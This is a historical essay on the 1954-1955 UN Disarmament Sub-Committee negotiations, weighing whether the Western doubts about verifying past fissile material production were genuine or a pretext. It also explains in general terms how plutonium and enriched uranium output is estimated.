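# Were Western verification doubts in the 1955 disarmament talks genuine or a pretext?

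## The disarmament talks of 1954 and 1955

From 1954 to 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada negotiated, without reaching agreement, over a treaty that would have cut their armies and abolished nuclear weapons. They met in the Sub-Committee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation accepted much of what the Western delegations had been asking for. In early September the American delegation suspended its commitment to its earlier positions. One of its reasons was that inspectors could no longer account for all the bomb material that states had already made.

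People have argued about that technical reason ever since. Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who spent much of his life working on disarmament, thought that the Western governments did not want to disarm and had backed away from their own plan once Moscow accepted it. But the order of events matters, because American officials had been worrying in secret about the same accounting problem before the Soviet offer.

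### Five governments, one treaty

In 1953 the UN General Assembly suggested that the powers most involved look for a solution in private. Britain proposed a five-member group for these talks, and the Disarmament Commission approved it on 19 April 1954 by 9 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The Soviet Union had wanted to add the People's Republic of China, Czechoslovakia and India, but lost that vote 10 to 1, according to the *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954). The group therefore had one Soviet delegate and four Western ones, including Canada's. Canada had neither a large army nor a nuclear bomb. It had a seat because of its part in atomic energy, according to an August 1955 newspaper report, *The West And Soviet To Take New Look At Arms Control*.

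In these talks, "disarmament" meant more than the ceilings and freezes of later arms control. The United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1955) quotes the General Assembly's definition of the goal from November 1954. States would make major reductions in all armed forces and conventional arms, completely give up the use and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and convert their existing stocks to peaceful purposes. An international control organ would have enough power to guarantee these measures. The programme also had to ensure that no state "would have cause to fear its security was endangered" while it was being carried out.

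Because of that last condition, troops and bombs ended up in one treaty. The Soviet Union had the advantage in troops and the United States in bombs, and neither wanted to give up its advantage while the other side kept its own. Cutting bombs first would leave Western Europe facing the Soviet army without the weapon its governments relied on to deter it, while cutting armies first would reduce Moscow's main asset and leave the American stockpile intact. The solution was to disarm in stages, trading some troops for some bombs at each stage, so most of the disagreement was about sequence.

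The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate troop cuts. Since 1948 the Soviet Union had proposed that each great power cut its forces by a third. A proportional cut preserves the ratio between armies. If, for example, armies of 4.5 million and 3 million men were cut to 3 million and 2 million, the larger would still be 50 percent bigger. The Western delegations wanted fixed ceilings instead, between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. Anthony Nutting, the British delegate, said these levels would "break up the mass armies of the world". According to Hansard (1955), the official report of House of Commons debates, he also told the House that when someone asked the Soviet delegate how many men a one-third cut would leave his country, the delegate replied that Moscow would supply the figure after everyone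 had signed.

### Fissile material, inspection, verification

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction in a bomb. A state that keeps a hidden store of it can build weapons again, so a ban on nuclear weapons is only as reliable as the world's knowledge of where this material is.

Inspection means gathering evidence by visiting a plant, reading its books, weighing its output and photographing it from the air. Verification means concluding from that evidence whether a state has kept its promise. Verification can fail even when inspection is thorough. Inspectors living at a reactor can watch what it makes from now on, but not what it made six years ago. They have to estimate past output from the plant's history and compare the estimate with the material they can find and measure. The difference is the accounting gap.

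The delegates mostly spoke of "control", which covered both inspection and enforcement. Selwyn Lloyd, the Minister of State who led for Britain in 1954, wanted a control organ that could detect evasions, act at once to stop them, and enforce its decisions without any government's veto. Above all, he wanted its officers in place with their equipment when the first cuts began.

### From the Anglo-French plan to the 10 May proposal

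The Sub-Committee held 19 meetings at Lancaster House in London between 13 May and 22 June 1954. On 11 June Britain and France proposed a programme in three phases, which Lloyd described to the Commons (Hansard, 1954). In a preliminary phase the signatories would set up and position the control organ. They would then make half of the agreed conventional cuts and stop manufacturing nuclear weapons. In the final phase they would make the remaining cuts and eliminate their nuclear weapons. The control organ would decide when to move from each phase to the next.

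The Soviet delegate would not discuss the plan in detail unless the West first accepted an immediate, unsupervised ban on the use of nuclear weapons. After that he offered total prohibition and the one-third cuts, to take effect at the same time as the "establishment" of a control organ. Lloyd took "establishment" to mean that the parties would only begin negotiating the organ's powers once the bans were in force.

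In response to Lloyd's report on 28 June, Noel-Baker asked whether the minister and his advisers were satisfied that abolishing weapons of mass destruction was "technically practicable". Lloyd did not quite say yes, and he agreed that the past seven years had made a prohibition much harder to enforce than it would have been under the Baruch plan, the American scheme of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. But he said Britain stood by its proposals and would write them into any treaty the parties could agree on. A British minister had conceded in public, almost a year before the Soviet offer, that a prohibition was becoming harder to enforce.

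On 30 September 1954 the Soviet Union announced at the United Nations that it accepted the Anglo-French plan as the basis for a draft convention. A few weeks later Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, told the Commons that this was a "welcome reply", though he still expected difficulties (Hansard, 1954). The five members of the Sub-Committee then jointly sponsored a resolution that defined the goal of the talks, and the General Assembly passed it unanimously on 4 November.

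The harmony of autumn 1954 did not last through the winter. When the Sub-Committee met again in London on 25 February 1955, it spent most of its first three weeks on a new Soviet proposal to destroy existing nuclear stocks without banning further production. Nutting considered this a significant retreat from the autumn. In March and April the Western delegations submitted a series of papers covering the order of the stages, the force ceilings, the aims of nuclear disarmament and the principles of control. On 19 April Britain and France moved closer to the Soviet position on timing. Their original plan delayed the elimination of nuclear weapons until all conventional cuts were complete, but they now allowed it to begin once three-quarters of the cuts had been made.

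That March, the American delegation also told the Sub-Committee that it had become difficult to account fully for past production of nuclear material, and that this raised doubt about whether any plan then in sight could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons. On 19 March President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, as his Special Assistant for Disarmament. According to the Eisenhower Library, Stassen's staff was to produce broad studies that would become American policy once the National Security Council had concurred and the President had approved them. The United States was therefore backing the Anglo-French plan in London while beginning to rethink its whole position in Washington.

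For weeks the Soviet delegate had been saying that the latest Western papers did not advance the work at all. On 10 May 1955, however, the Soviet government proposed a plan that adopted the Western force ceilings and the three-quarters rule, and it admitted that secret weapon-making could escape international control. Nutting told the Commons on 13 June that the change was "an important step forward" (Hansard, 1955). He added that he could not yet tell whether the powers Moscow would grant the control organ were adequate, and he called the organ "the nub of the whole question".

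### From Geneva to the General Assembly vote

The London session closed on 18 May, eight days after the Soviet offer, so that the Western governments could study the offer. Stassen sent his first full report to the National Security Council on 26 May, and the Council had a further volume before it on 30 June, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*.

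In July the heads of government of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met at Geneva. On 21 July Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the two largest powers would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air, to guard against surprise attack. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, restated the 10 May proposal the same day and added a pledge by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons first while a treaty was pending. The British suggested joint inspection teams on either side of the line dividing Europe, and the French wanted states to cut military spending and put some of the savings into development. The summaries of all four proposals in the United Nations' *Annual Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization* (1956) show how much they differed in scale. Eisenhower's measure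 could start without the disarmament treaty that Bulganin was still proposing.

The four leaders sent the subject back to the Sub-Committee, which reconvened in New York on 29 August. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement by the President Concerning New York Meeting*, called the resumed talks the first of the Geneva decisions to face a practical test. Stassen had already warned the Soviet chargé d'affaires on 25 August that the United States would treat its earlier positions as "reserved and inactive", according to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). He explained that it would neither withdraw nor reaffirm them, and that many needed new study in the light of the inspection programme. In early September the American delegation formally told the Sub-Committee the same thing. This statement, the reservation, outlasted the session. Lodge, in *Letter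 From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)*, later urged that Stassen be given authority to lift it, particularly where it applied to conventional cuts.

The effect on the agenda shows in the list of 25 papers annexed to the Sub-Committee's second report, which accompanies the United Nations' *Letter dated 25 November 1955 from the Chairman of the Disarmament Commission* (1955). The 10 May proposal is number 15. The last six papers come after the Geneva proposals. They are all American, French or British and concern inspection or control, and none proposes a number of troops or a date for giving up a weapon.

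The Sub-Committee adopted that report on 7 October, after 18 meetings. The four foreign ministers discussed the same issues at Geneva in October and November, and the question then went to the General Assembly. There the four Western members of the Sub-Committee introduced a draft without the Soviet Union, a year after all five had sponsored one together. They revised it twice to incorporate amendments from India, the Soviet Union and others. The final text kept comprehensive disarmament as the goal and gave priority, as initial steps, to Open Skies, to Bulganin's plan for control posts at strategic points, and to whatever disarmament with safeguards was "now feasible". Its preamble noted that "special technical difficulties" had arisen in detecting and controlling nuclear weapons material.

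The Assembly adopted the resolution on 16 December 1955 by 56 votes to 7. The delegates had first voted on much of the text paragraph by paragraph, at the Soviet Union's request, and the paragraph about technical difficulties drew 9 votes against, two more than the whole resolution.

### True, sincere, decisive

The speeches of that last afternoon, recorded in the United Nations' *559th Plenary Meeting* (1955), already contain most of the later dispute. Víctor Andrés Belaúnde of Peru told the Assembly that scientists had found no way to locate a state's nuclear stocks, and that controlling them was for the moment impossible. He was optimistic that some new kind of radar might solve the problem within years or even months. V. K. Krishna Menon of India agreed that nobody could find a hidden bomb but denied that this was news, asking whether anyone had ever suggested that scientists knew how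 to find one. Vasily Kuznetsov of the Soviet Union said that whenever agreement was near, somebody found "pretexts" to prevent it.

These three statements address different questions. Belaúnde was asking whether the doubt was true, that is, whether inspectors in 1955 could have established accurately enough to matter how much fissile material a state had made and where it was. The answer depends on physics and bookkeeping, not on what anyone in Washington wanted. Menon granted the difficulty but complained that governments were presenting an old problem as a new one, which raises the question of whether the officials who voiced the doubt believed it. What they wrote to each other in secret is better evidence of that than anything they said in New York.

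Kuznetsov's charge is about what causes a government to refuse an agreement. A doubt is decisive if the government would have accepted the agreement without it. A pretext is a stated reason that did not cause the refusal, though it may be true. An official may correctly believe, and say in public, that nobody can account for old plutonium, yet refuse because he wants to keep his bombs. A government may also reject a workable treaty because it is honestly mistaken about what inspectors can do. In this report, a verification barrier is any limit on what inspection can establish that a government gives as a reason for refusing, whichever of these cases applies.

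The choice between "genuine" and "pretext" also does not cover a government with several reasons for refusing, each enough by itself. Such a government would still have refused if the verification problem had been solved, so its doubts were not decisive. But they were hardly a mere excuse, because they would have led it to refuse even without the other reasons. Washington, London and Paris each had armies or bombs at stake in 1955, and the answer may not be the same for all three.

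## The charge of a Western retreat, and how far Moscow had met Western terms

The best-known Western version of Kuznetsov's charge is in Philip Noel-Baker's book *The Arms Race* (1958). Noel-Baker, a Quaker, had worked on the League of Nations at the Paris peace conference of 1919. In 1932 he assisted Arthur Henderson, president of the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, and saw the conference fail. He later served in Clement Attlee's Labour government and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959.

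His charge assumes that Moscow accepted the West's own terms on 10 May 1955. If it did, the September reservation looks very bad for the Western governments, but if it accepted only the terms that suited it, those governments had much less to retreat from.

### Noel-Baker's case

Noel-Baker called 10 May 1955 "the moment of hope". By his account, the Western delegations had long demanded fixed force ceilings, a late nuclear ban and international inspection. In his view, Moscow now gave way on the first two and moved a long way towards the Western position on inspection.

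The Western delegates' first reactions support him. Jules Moch of France called the Soviet move "historic" the day it was made, because it repeated earlier Western proposals, and added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". Two days later James Wadsworth, the American delegate, said he was gratified that Moscow had accepted Western concepts "in a large measure". The Canadian delegate spoke of "a marked advance" and Nutting of "a significant advance". These remarks come from the Sub-Committee's records, which Clemens and Griffiths (1965) used in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of Soviet negotiating behaviour.

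The charge rests mainly on what the Western governments did next. The Western majority adjourned the Sub-Committee on 18 May despite a protest from the Soviet delegation, which wanted to continue so that the heads of government would have the basis of an agreement when they met in July. At Geneva, the Western leaders did not mention the positions their delegates had argued for in the spring. Their only reply to Bulganin's version of the plan was that fixed control posts were not enough to guard against surprise attack. Then, on 6 September, Stassen announced the reservation.

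Noel-Baker reasoned that a government that wants an agreement, and hears the other side accept its main terms, will haggle over the rest. In his view, the Western governments changed the subject instead, which showed that they had not wanted the agreement. In July 1960 he told the Commons that there had been "three real chances" to end the arms race since the First World War, in 1925, 1932 and 1955, and that a British government had played a part he regretted in each (Hansard, 1960).

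In the same speech he explained how he thought this happened, quoting Nutting's recollection that a "gaunt, grey giant", the Ministry of Defence, hovers behind every disarmament delegation. He felt certain that the Pentagon had made the final decision on a Western disarmament paper of March 1960, and he thought it embarrassed the delegates who had to defend it. His charge of bad faith therefore does not require Moch or Nutting to have been lying in May 1955, since they could have been sincere and then lost the argument at home. But his certainty about the Pentagon came mostly from reading the 1960 paper, and it is not evidence about 1955.

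He also argued that the more one distrusted the Russians, the stronger the case was for a treaty that would take away their bombers, submarines and tank divisions, and that the way to find out whether Khrushchev meant to cheat was to take up his offers. This makes his position stronger, because it does not require Moscow to have been sincere in 1955, only that the West could have tested the offer at little risk. Its weak point is the assumption that the treaty would really have taken the weapons away, since a state with a hidden store of fissile material would have kept some of them.

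Noel-Baker also used the word "accepted" broadly. In the 1960 debate he said that Khrushchev had adopted Moch's proposal to abolish the means of delivering nuclear weapons at the first stage of a treaty. David Ormsby-Gore, the Minister of State, interrupted to read out a statement in which Moch called this "completely incorrect". Noel-Baker replied that he knew about the denial, but that Khrushchev had accepted the proposal all the same. He counted a proposal as accepted if the other side adopted its central measure, even if its author had attached different conditions. A foreign ministry that considers those conditions essential will find no acceptance in the same document. Much of the dispute over May 1955 is about what counts as acceptance.

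Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, argues in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that both superpowers made sweeping proposals and took care to include conditions the other could not accept. Each could then look willing to disarm while its arsenal grew. Acceptance therefore embarrassed whichever side had made the offer, and on her account this happened to the Western governments in 1955. If she is right, the Soviet proposal of 10 May should also contain some conditions that the West could not accept, which Noel-Baker's account would not lead us to expect.

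### The terms compared

The Soviet plan would have completed disarmament in two one-year stages, in 1956 and 1957. The table compares its terms with Western delegations' earlier positions. Most of the table follows the comparison by Clemens and Griffiths.

| Issue | Western position | 10 May proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force ceilings | 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China; 650,000 each for Britain and France | The same figures | Accepted |
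| Opening freeze on forces | At 1954 levels | At 1954 levels | Accepted |
| Start of nuclear elimination | After 75 percent of conventional cuts (Britain and France only) | After 75 percent of conventional cuts | Accepted |
| Control organ | One organ whose powers grow | One organ whose powers grow | Accepted |
| Inspectors' access | Wherever their duties require | Unrestricted, but only to places that the treaty puts under control | Partly accepted |
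| Inspectors in position | Before each stage begins | As each stage begins | Refused |
| Move to the next stage | Depends on the control organ's report | Follows a fixed timetable | Refused |
| Action against violators | By the control organ, with no veto (Lloyd, 1954) | By the Security Council, with the veto | Refused |
| Ground control posts | No such demand | At large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, in the first stage | Soviet addition |
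| Foreign bases | No such demand | All closed in 1956 and 1957 | Soviet addition |
| Nuclear tests | A ban only as part of a safeguarded disarmament treaty (United States) | A ban in the first stage, under an international commission | Soviet addition |
| Political settlements | A matter for other talks | Needed before broad disarmament | Soviet addition |

Moscow therefore accepted four of the eight Western demands, met a fifth partway and refused three. The concessions were large. The New Republic's *When the Big Four Meet*, a contemporary article, put the number of Soviet men in uniform at five million. A one-third cut would have left 3.3 million, while the Western ceiling, which Moscow now accepted, would have left 1.5 million at most.

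On the same rough figure, the Soviet Union would have had to discharge 3.5 million men altogether. In March it held that nuclear disarmament should begin at the start of the second stage, after half the cuts, when it would still have had 3.25 million men. The Anglo-French plan of 1954 delayed nuclear disarmament until the Soviet army was down to 1.5 million. Britain and France then offered a compromise, which Moscow accepted. Nuclear disarmament would begin after 75 percent of the cuts, when the Soviet army would number about 2.4 million, halfway between the two earlier positions.

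But the compromise was never an American offer. The United States and Canada had not approved the Anglo-French paper of 19 April and were waiting to see how Moscow responded, a point Soviet historians later stressed. Britain and France had also attached conditions to it. Nutting told the Commons in June, according to Hansard, that the offer held only if the parties agreed on drastic conventional cuts and on "a really effective system of international control". So on this item Washington had no position of its own to retreat from, and London and Paris could say that Moscow had met one of their two conditions. The United States had, however, proposed the force ceilings itself, together with Britain and France, in 1952.

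The three refusals all concern control, and each would have affected what inspectors could find out. A control organ that arrives on the day the cuts begin has not counted the forces beforehand, so it has to trust the government's opening figure when it measures the reduction.

The timetable determined what would happen if something went wrong. Under the Western rule, the next stage could not begin until the control organ reported that every government had finished the current one. The Soviet rule started each stage on a fixed date, so a government that suspected cheating would have had to break the treaty to stop disarming. Western delegates called this "total automatism". But Moscow reasonably worried that an organ with a Western majority could go on finding fault with the first stage after the Soviet army had shrunk and while the American bombs were still in place. Soviet officials saw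 the Western rule as a remnant of the Baruch plan.

Access is the hardest item to classify. The Western formula gave inspectors unrestricted access to any installation they needed to see to do their job. The Soviet formula also used the word "unrestricted", but it limited access to what the inspectors' functions required and to establishments "subject to control", which the parties still had to specify. The two formulas differ little for declared army camps but greatly for nuclear weapons, because a secret plant would not be among the establishments the parties had specified.

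Clemens and Griffiths note that Moscow left all enforcement against violators to the Security Council, where it and three of the four Western members of the Sub-Committee had vetoes. Under the 10 May terms, a great power that inspectors caught cheating could therefore have blocked any action against itself.

Of the additions, the demand to close all foreign bases within two years is the most likely to be one of Myrdal's unacceptable conditions. It would have removed American forces from Europe on a schedule, regardless of the state of the inspection system. But Bulganin dropped this demand at Geneva in July, along with the two-year timetable and the list of political settlements. The Soviet plan was therefore easier to accept when Stassen announced the reservation than when Western delegates praised it in May, which supports Noel-Baker's case. However, Bulganin also added a clause limiting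 the armed forces of smaller states to between 150,000 and 200,000 men, while NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000.

The test ban was also new, since no great power had proposed one before. Eisenhower had told a news conference in February that the United States saw nothing to gain from a ban on thermonuclear tests outside a proper disarmament agreement. The Soviet plan formally made the ban part of such an agreement, but put it in the first stage, before the control organ would have had most of its powers.

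Politicians described this mixed record in different ways. In November 1955 William Warbey, a Labour member, asked Harold Macmillan, by then Foreign Secretary, which parts of the 10 May proposal Britain accepted and which it rejected. Macmillan said that it contained several suggestions "long urged by the Western Powers", but that the West had made them on condition of effective control. When Warbey pressed him to name the remaining gap, Macmillan answered that the Soviet government had "never accepted control", according to Hansard (1955). This was an overstatement, since Nutting had told the same House five months earlier that Moscow had accepted a single control organ with expanding powers. Macmillan could instead have named the three specific refusals listed in the table.

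Leo Mates of Yugoslavia, whose government belonged to neither bloc, gave a fairer account to the General Assembly's First Committee on 8 December. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Eight Hundred and Seventh Meeting* (1955), he counted the general acceptance of force ceilings, and considerable agreement on a plan in stages, among the year's positive results. He said that discussion of other proposals had then overtaken this work, and that the new approach, which started from the technical difficulty of supervising the elimination of nuclear weapons, had itself become the main source of controversy. He accepted that the difficulty was formidable, but he also thought that nearly all the open questions concerned control. That view agrees with the table and fits less well with Noel-Baker's account.

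Four days later the Soviet delegation tried to get the Assembly to record the progress. Its amendments would have welcomed the agreement on objectives and the "rapprochement" on several important questions, including force levels and the phasing of nuclear disarmament. According to the United Nations, the First Committee rejected the two amendments to the preamble, one by 30 votes to 5 with 20 abstentions and the other by 36 to 11 with 9 abstentions. It also rejected, by 39 to 6, a Soviet amendment to give priority to the proposals of 10 May and 21 July.

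### The admission about secret weapon-making

In a separate part of the 10 May document, on control, the Soviet government unexpectedly stated that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspection and for "organizing the clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons". Bulganin repeated the point the next day at the conference that founded the Warsaw Pact, saying, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control".

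This can be read as candour. For years the Soviet Union had demanded a simple ban on nuclear weapons without inspection, and the West had always replied that a state could keep bombs in secret. Moscow now agreed. Clemens and Griffiths think that this effectively ended the old demand. A government interested only in propaganda would have had little reason to volunteer that its own long-standing demand was unworkable.

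The rest of the passage makes it look less generous. Moscow argued that states did not trust each other enough to open the factories on which their security depended, and that an agreement claiming to authorise such inspection "would create a false sense of security". A Western official who thought inspectors might miss a hidden bomb plant would conclude that they needed wider powers. Moscow shared that premise but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It wanted to settle the main Cold War disputes and set up the control posts first, and let trust grow. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that thorough inspection would then become either acceptable, which Moscow never promised, or unnecessary.

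An army preparing to invade has to move through ports and railway junctions, where observers can see it, while a bomb can be hidden in a cellar. The control posts might therefore have given some warning of an attack even if the nuclear ban was being evaded. They would have been much less useful against bombers flying from airfields deep inside a country, unless every airfield had a post.

The Soviet plan still had a central contradiction. It said that no one could reliably detect secret weapon-making, yet it called for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons by the end of 1957. If that was true, no government could know whether the others had complied. The United States, which had the most bombs, would have given up a known arsenal in return for a promise it could not verify.

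The Soviet admission is awkward for both sides of the dispute over pretexts. Noel-Baker cannot treat the verification doubt as something Washington made up, because the Soviet government had put a version of it in writing four months before the reservation. In September the Western delegates cited the difficulties in Moscow's own statement when they called for more research on control. But the Anglo-French plan ended in the same total prohibition, and a hidden bomb plant would have defeated it just as easily, so any doubt the admission raised about the 10 May proposal also applied to the West's own plan. Bulganin left the passage out of his July version without resolving the difficulty.

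### What Moscow wanted

It is much harder to establish whether the Soviet government would have signed and kept such a treaty. *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament* (Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths, 1965), the main report of the MIT project, describes two possible motives. Soviet leaders might have wanted disarmament for its own sake because they feared nuclear war. But a conciliatory position also helped to reduce tension with the West in general, and they might have adopted it only for that purpose, with no real intention of accepting serious inspection. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths did not think the public record was enough to tell which motive they had.

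Soviet leaders had Germany in mind. West Germany joined NATO on 9 May, the day before the Soviet proposal. In June Reginald Paget, a Labour member, asked Nutting whether the Soviet terms depended on there being no German contribution to Western defence, and Nutting said the terms did not mention one. Soviet interest in Germany is easier to see in July, when Bulganin added the limit on smaller armies. The 10 May offer also came on the day the West invited Moscow to a summit, and Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Soviet leaders wanted to prepare the atmosphere for it.

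The best-supported motive is the cost of the army, because Moscow acted on it without a treaty. The New Republic described a state straining to build nuclear weapons, keep five million men in uniform, supply China's industry and raise living standards at once. The Soviet government then announced that it had cut its forces by 640,000 men in 1955 and would cut another 1.2 million by May 1957, disbanding 63 divisions and separate brigades and laying up 375 warships. These figures are in a volume of speeches and declarations from the U.S.S.R. Supreme Soviet (1956), and no foreign inspector checked them. If they are right, Soviet leaders wanted a smaller army, but not necessarily one as small as the treaty required. Subtracting both cuts from five million leaves about 3.2 million men, more than twice the ceiling that Moscow had accepted.

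Even these cuts did not reassure everyone in the West. One of the Soviet speakers quoted General Alfred Gruenther, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, as saying that the second reduction might increase the Soviet Union's power to make war. He also complained that John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, would rather see the men stay in the army than go to work in Soviet industry. The speaker was hostile to Dulles, so his account is weak evidence of what Dulles thought. But released soldiers could take factory jobs, and a limit on troop numbers would not have prevented that.

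Propaganda was also part of Moscow's purpose. The Sub-Committee met in private, yet the 10 May proposal appeared in print the same evening. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told the party's Central Committee in July 1955 that the proposals gave Moscow the possibility of "taking the initiative". His speech, which became available to historians when the Soviet archives opened, is consistent with either a propaganda motive or a sincere one, since a leader who wants an agreement also likes to have the initiative. The historian Vojtech Mastny thinks Khrushchev's interest in disarmament was genuine, because Khrushchev believed that the Soviet Union could rely less on military power and would benefit from a less militarised Cold War.

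These motives are compatible. Khrushchev could have wanted a cheaper army, a weaker West Germany and good publicity, and have been ready to sign a treaty that gave him all three. But there is no sign that he was prepared to let foreign inspectors go where they liked. Moscow made its concessions of 10 May on subjects where it had something to gain from agreement, and refused to yield on most questions of control.

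### The British counter-charge

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had told the Sub-Committee that the West had retreated from its own force ceiling of 1.5 million men. In 1956 the British delegate replied, in a record that the United Nations published, that it was Moscow that had retreated. In May 1955 the Soviet government had made political settlements a condition of large-scale disarmament, and it had since withdrawn that condition. It had also linked nuclear to conventional disarmament, and had then dropped nuclear disarmament from its plan.

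Britain's complaint about political settlements is peculiar because it blamed Moscow for dropping a condition that the American, British and French governments had disliked in 1955. They had thought that the condition might let Moscow postpone the useful parts of its proposal indefinitely, and they counted it as a reason to doubt Soviet sincerity. By 1956, according to the Soviet speeches of that July, Western diplomats were saying that disarmament had to go together with a settlement of the German problem, so the two sides had more or less exchanged positions.

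The second complaint is stronger. The Soviet plan of 27 March 1956 covered conventional forces and an end to thermonuclear tests, but it contained no programme for abolishing nuclear weapons. The British delegate thought this omission very serious because of what he called the "fourth country" problem, the danger that more states would build bombs after the first three. Speakers in the U.S.S.R. Supreme Soviet said the change was an attempt to break the deadlock caused by the West's refusal to prohibit nuclear weapons. Moscow proposed to start with conventional forces and return to nuclear weapons when relations had improved. They added that British representatives had already suggested something similar. The British delegate agreed that Macmillan had suggested beginning with conventional forces, but denied that Macmillan had ever meant to leave nuclear weapons out.

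Whoever is right about that, the Soviet decision to drop nuclear disarmament cannot explain the American reservation. Washington reserved its position in September 1955, more than six months before Gromyko made the proposal that left nuclear disarmament out. The change does suggest that the Soviet commitment to the 10 May package was not very deep, or at least that it did not survive a Western refusal for long.

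The British defence was weak on the force ceilings. The delegate said that the West had never rejected the figure of 1.5 million, but was proposing 2.5 million for the first stage and was ready to negotiate a final number. In 1955, however, 1.5 million had been the most that the United States or the Soviet Union could keep at the end of the programme, and by 1956 there was no final figure. In July 1956 Gromyko accepted the Western first-stage figures as well. A year later, according to a memorandum that the U.S. State Department later published, the American delegation was considering a second reduction to not less than 2.1 million men. Further reductions might follow, "but not below 1.7 million", which was still above the 1955 ceiling.

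This is the best evidence for Noel-Baker's charge, because the accounting gap cannot explain it directly. Inspectors would have had to count soldiers under either ceiling, and a state's past plutonium production has no bearing on whether its army should have 1.5 million men or 1.7 million. A defender of the American position could answer that troops and nuclear weapons were parts of one bargain, and that a country unable to confirm that Soviet bombs were gone would want to keep more troops. But in 1960 Noel-Baker told the Commons that the Pentagon was insisting on 2.1 million men for the second stage of the plan then under discussion because it could not staff its overseas bases with fewer.

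## Why past production of bomb material could not be fully accounted for

The American doubt was about bomb material that governments had already made, whereas the Soviet admission of 10 May was about bombs that a government might make in secret after signing a treaty. Inspectors would have had to estimate past production from each plant's history, using different methods for plutonium and enriched uranium.

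### From heat to plutonium

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so governments make it in reactors. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993) explains how much a reactor makes by tracking where its neutrons go. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases heat and, on average, about 2.4 neutrons. One of these keeps the reaction going by splitting another atom. Other atoms absorb about 0.4 without splitting, and roughly one enters an atom of uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which then decays into plutonium over several days.

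Each split therefore yields about one atom of plutonium and a fixed amount of heat, so an inspector can use the heat as a measure of the plutonium. The rule of thumb is one gram per megawatt-day, which is a million watts of heat for a day:

plutonium (grams) ≈ average heat output (megawatts) × days of operation

A reactor that runs at 250 megawatts for 300 days makes about 75 kilograms.

The main difficulty is knowing the reactors' heat output. The first three American production reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, each had a design output of 250 megawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions*. If all three had run at that level from start-up until the end of 1946, except for one that the operators shut down that March, they would have made about 480 kilograms of plutonium. Wellerstein's *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) estimates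 that Hanford had separated only about 269 kilograms by then. Some of the difference was probably still in fuel waiting for chemical treatment, but the reactors also had severe technical problems after the war.

Later, an estimate based on a reactor's design would have been too low instead of too high. By the early 1960s engineers had raised the output of the oldest Hanford reactor to 2,210 megawatts, nearly nine times its design level. An inspector who knew only the building and its blueprints could therefore have badly overestimated or underestimated its output, depending on the period.

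Wellerstein's method shows how hard production records can be to obtain and read. The American government had kept its production figures secret because they would have revealed how many bombs it could make. In 2014 it released a copy of the plutonium graph with all the contents blacked out. Wellerstein found an older copy on barely legible microfilm, worked out what the unlabelled curves probably meant, and measured their height in pixels.

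Even a perfect heat record would not show how much plutonium a reactor had made. Operators can put lithium in a reactor instead of uranium-238 and use the spare neutrons to make tritium, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs, rather than plutonium. Inspectors who established the total number of neutrons would still have to take the government's word for how many had gone to each.

### Balancing the uranium

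Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235 by weight, and weapons typically use uranium with about 93 percent. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, the feed, and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder, the tails. Whatever goes in has to come out, so the plant must satisfy two equations, one for all the uranium and one for the uranium-235 alone:

F = P + T

x_F F = x_P P + x_T T

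F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Solving for the product gives:

P = F × (x_F − x_T) / (x_P − x_T)

Suppose an inspector knows that a plant took in exactly 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium and produced only uranium enriched to 93 percent. If the waste, called tails, contains 0.2 percent uranium-235, the plant made 5.5 tonnes. If it contains 0.3 percent, the plant made 4.4 tonnes. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the tails figure changes the estimate of bomb material by about a tonne.

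The inspector can narrow this down with a further quantity, separative work, which measures the effort of pulling the isotopes apart. Engineers can estimate it from a plant's equipment and electricity use. The formula is:

separative work = P V(x_P) + T V(x_T) − F V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

With 0.2 percent tails, a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes about 182 kilograms of feed and 236 units of separative work. With 0.3 percent tails, it takes about 226 kilograms of feed but only 200 units of work. An inspector who has good figures for both feed and work can therefore calculate the tails as well as the product.

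Fetter points out that a government could defeat this check by claiming to have made a larger quantity of low-enriched uranium, which is no use for bombs but would have needed the same feed and enrichment work. A tonne of 0.2 percent tails could be left over from making either 5.5 kilograms of bomb material or about 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. Hardly any nuclear power stations existed in 1955 to burn such fuel, but a government could have said it had used the fuel in its plutonium reactors.

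### Where the errors come from

Once the inspectors have a production figure, they add imports and subtract material that was used up in tests and reactors, lost to radioactive decay, exported or thrown away. An error in any of these figures changes the accounting gap.

Records can be false. Fetter thought that people who knew the plant well could invent an operating history without contradictions, although it would be difficult. The paper records of the 1950s would have had an advantage over later computer files because an examiner can test the age of paper and ink, but even a genuine record may contain an honest mistake.

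Material also sticks to ducts, glove boxes and machinery, and nobody knows exactly how much is there until workers take the plant apart. Small biases in measuring instruments add up over the years if they always run in the same direction.

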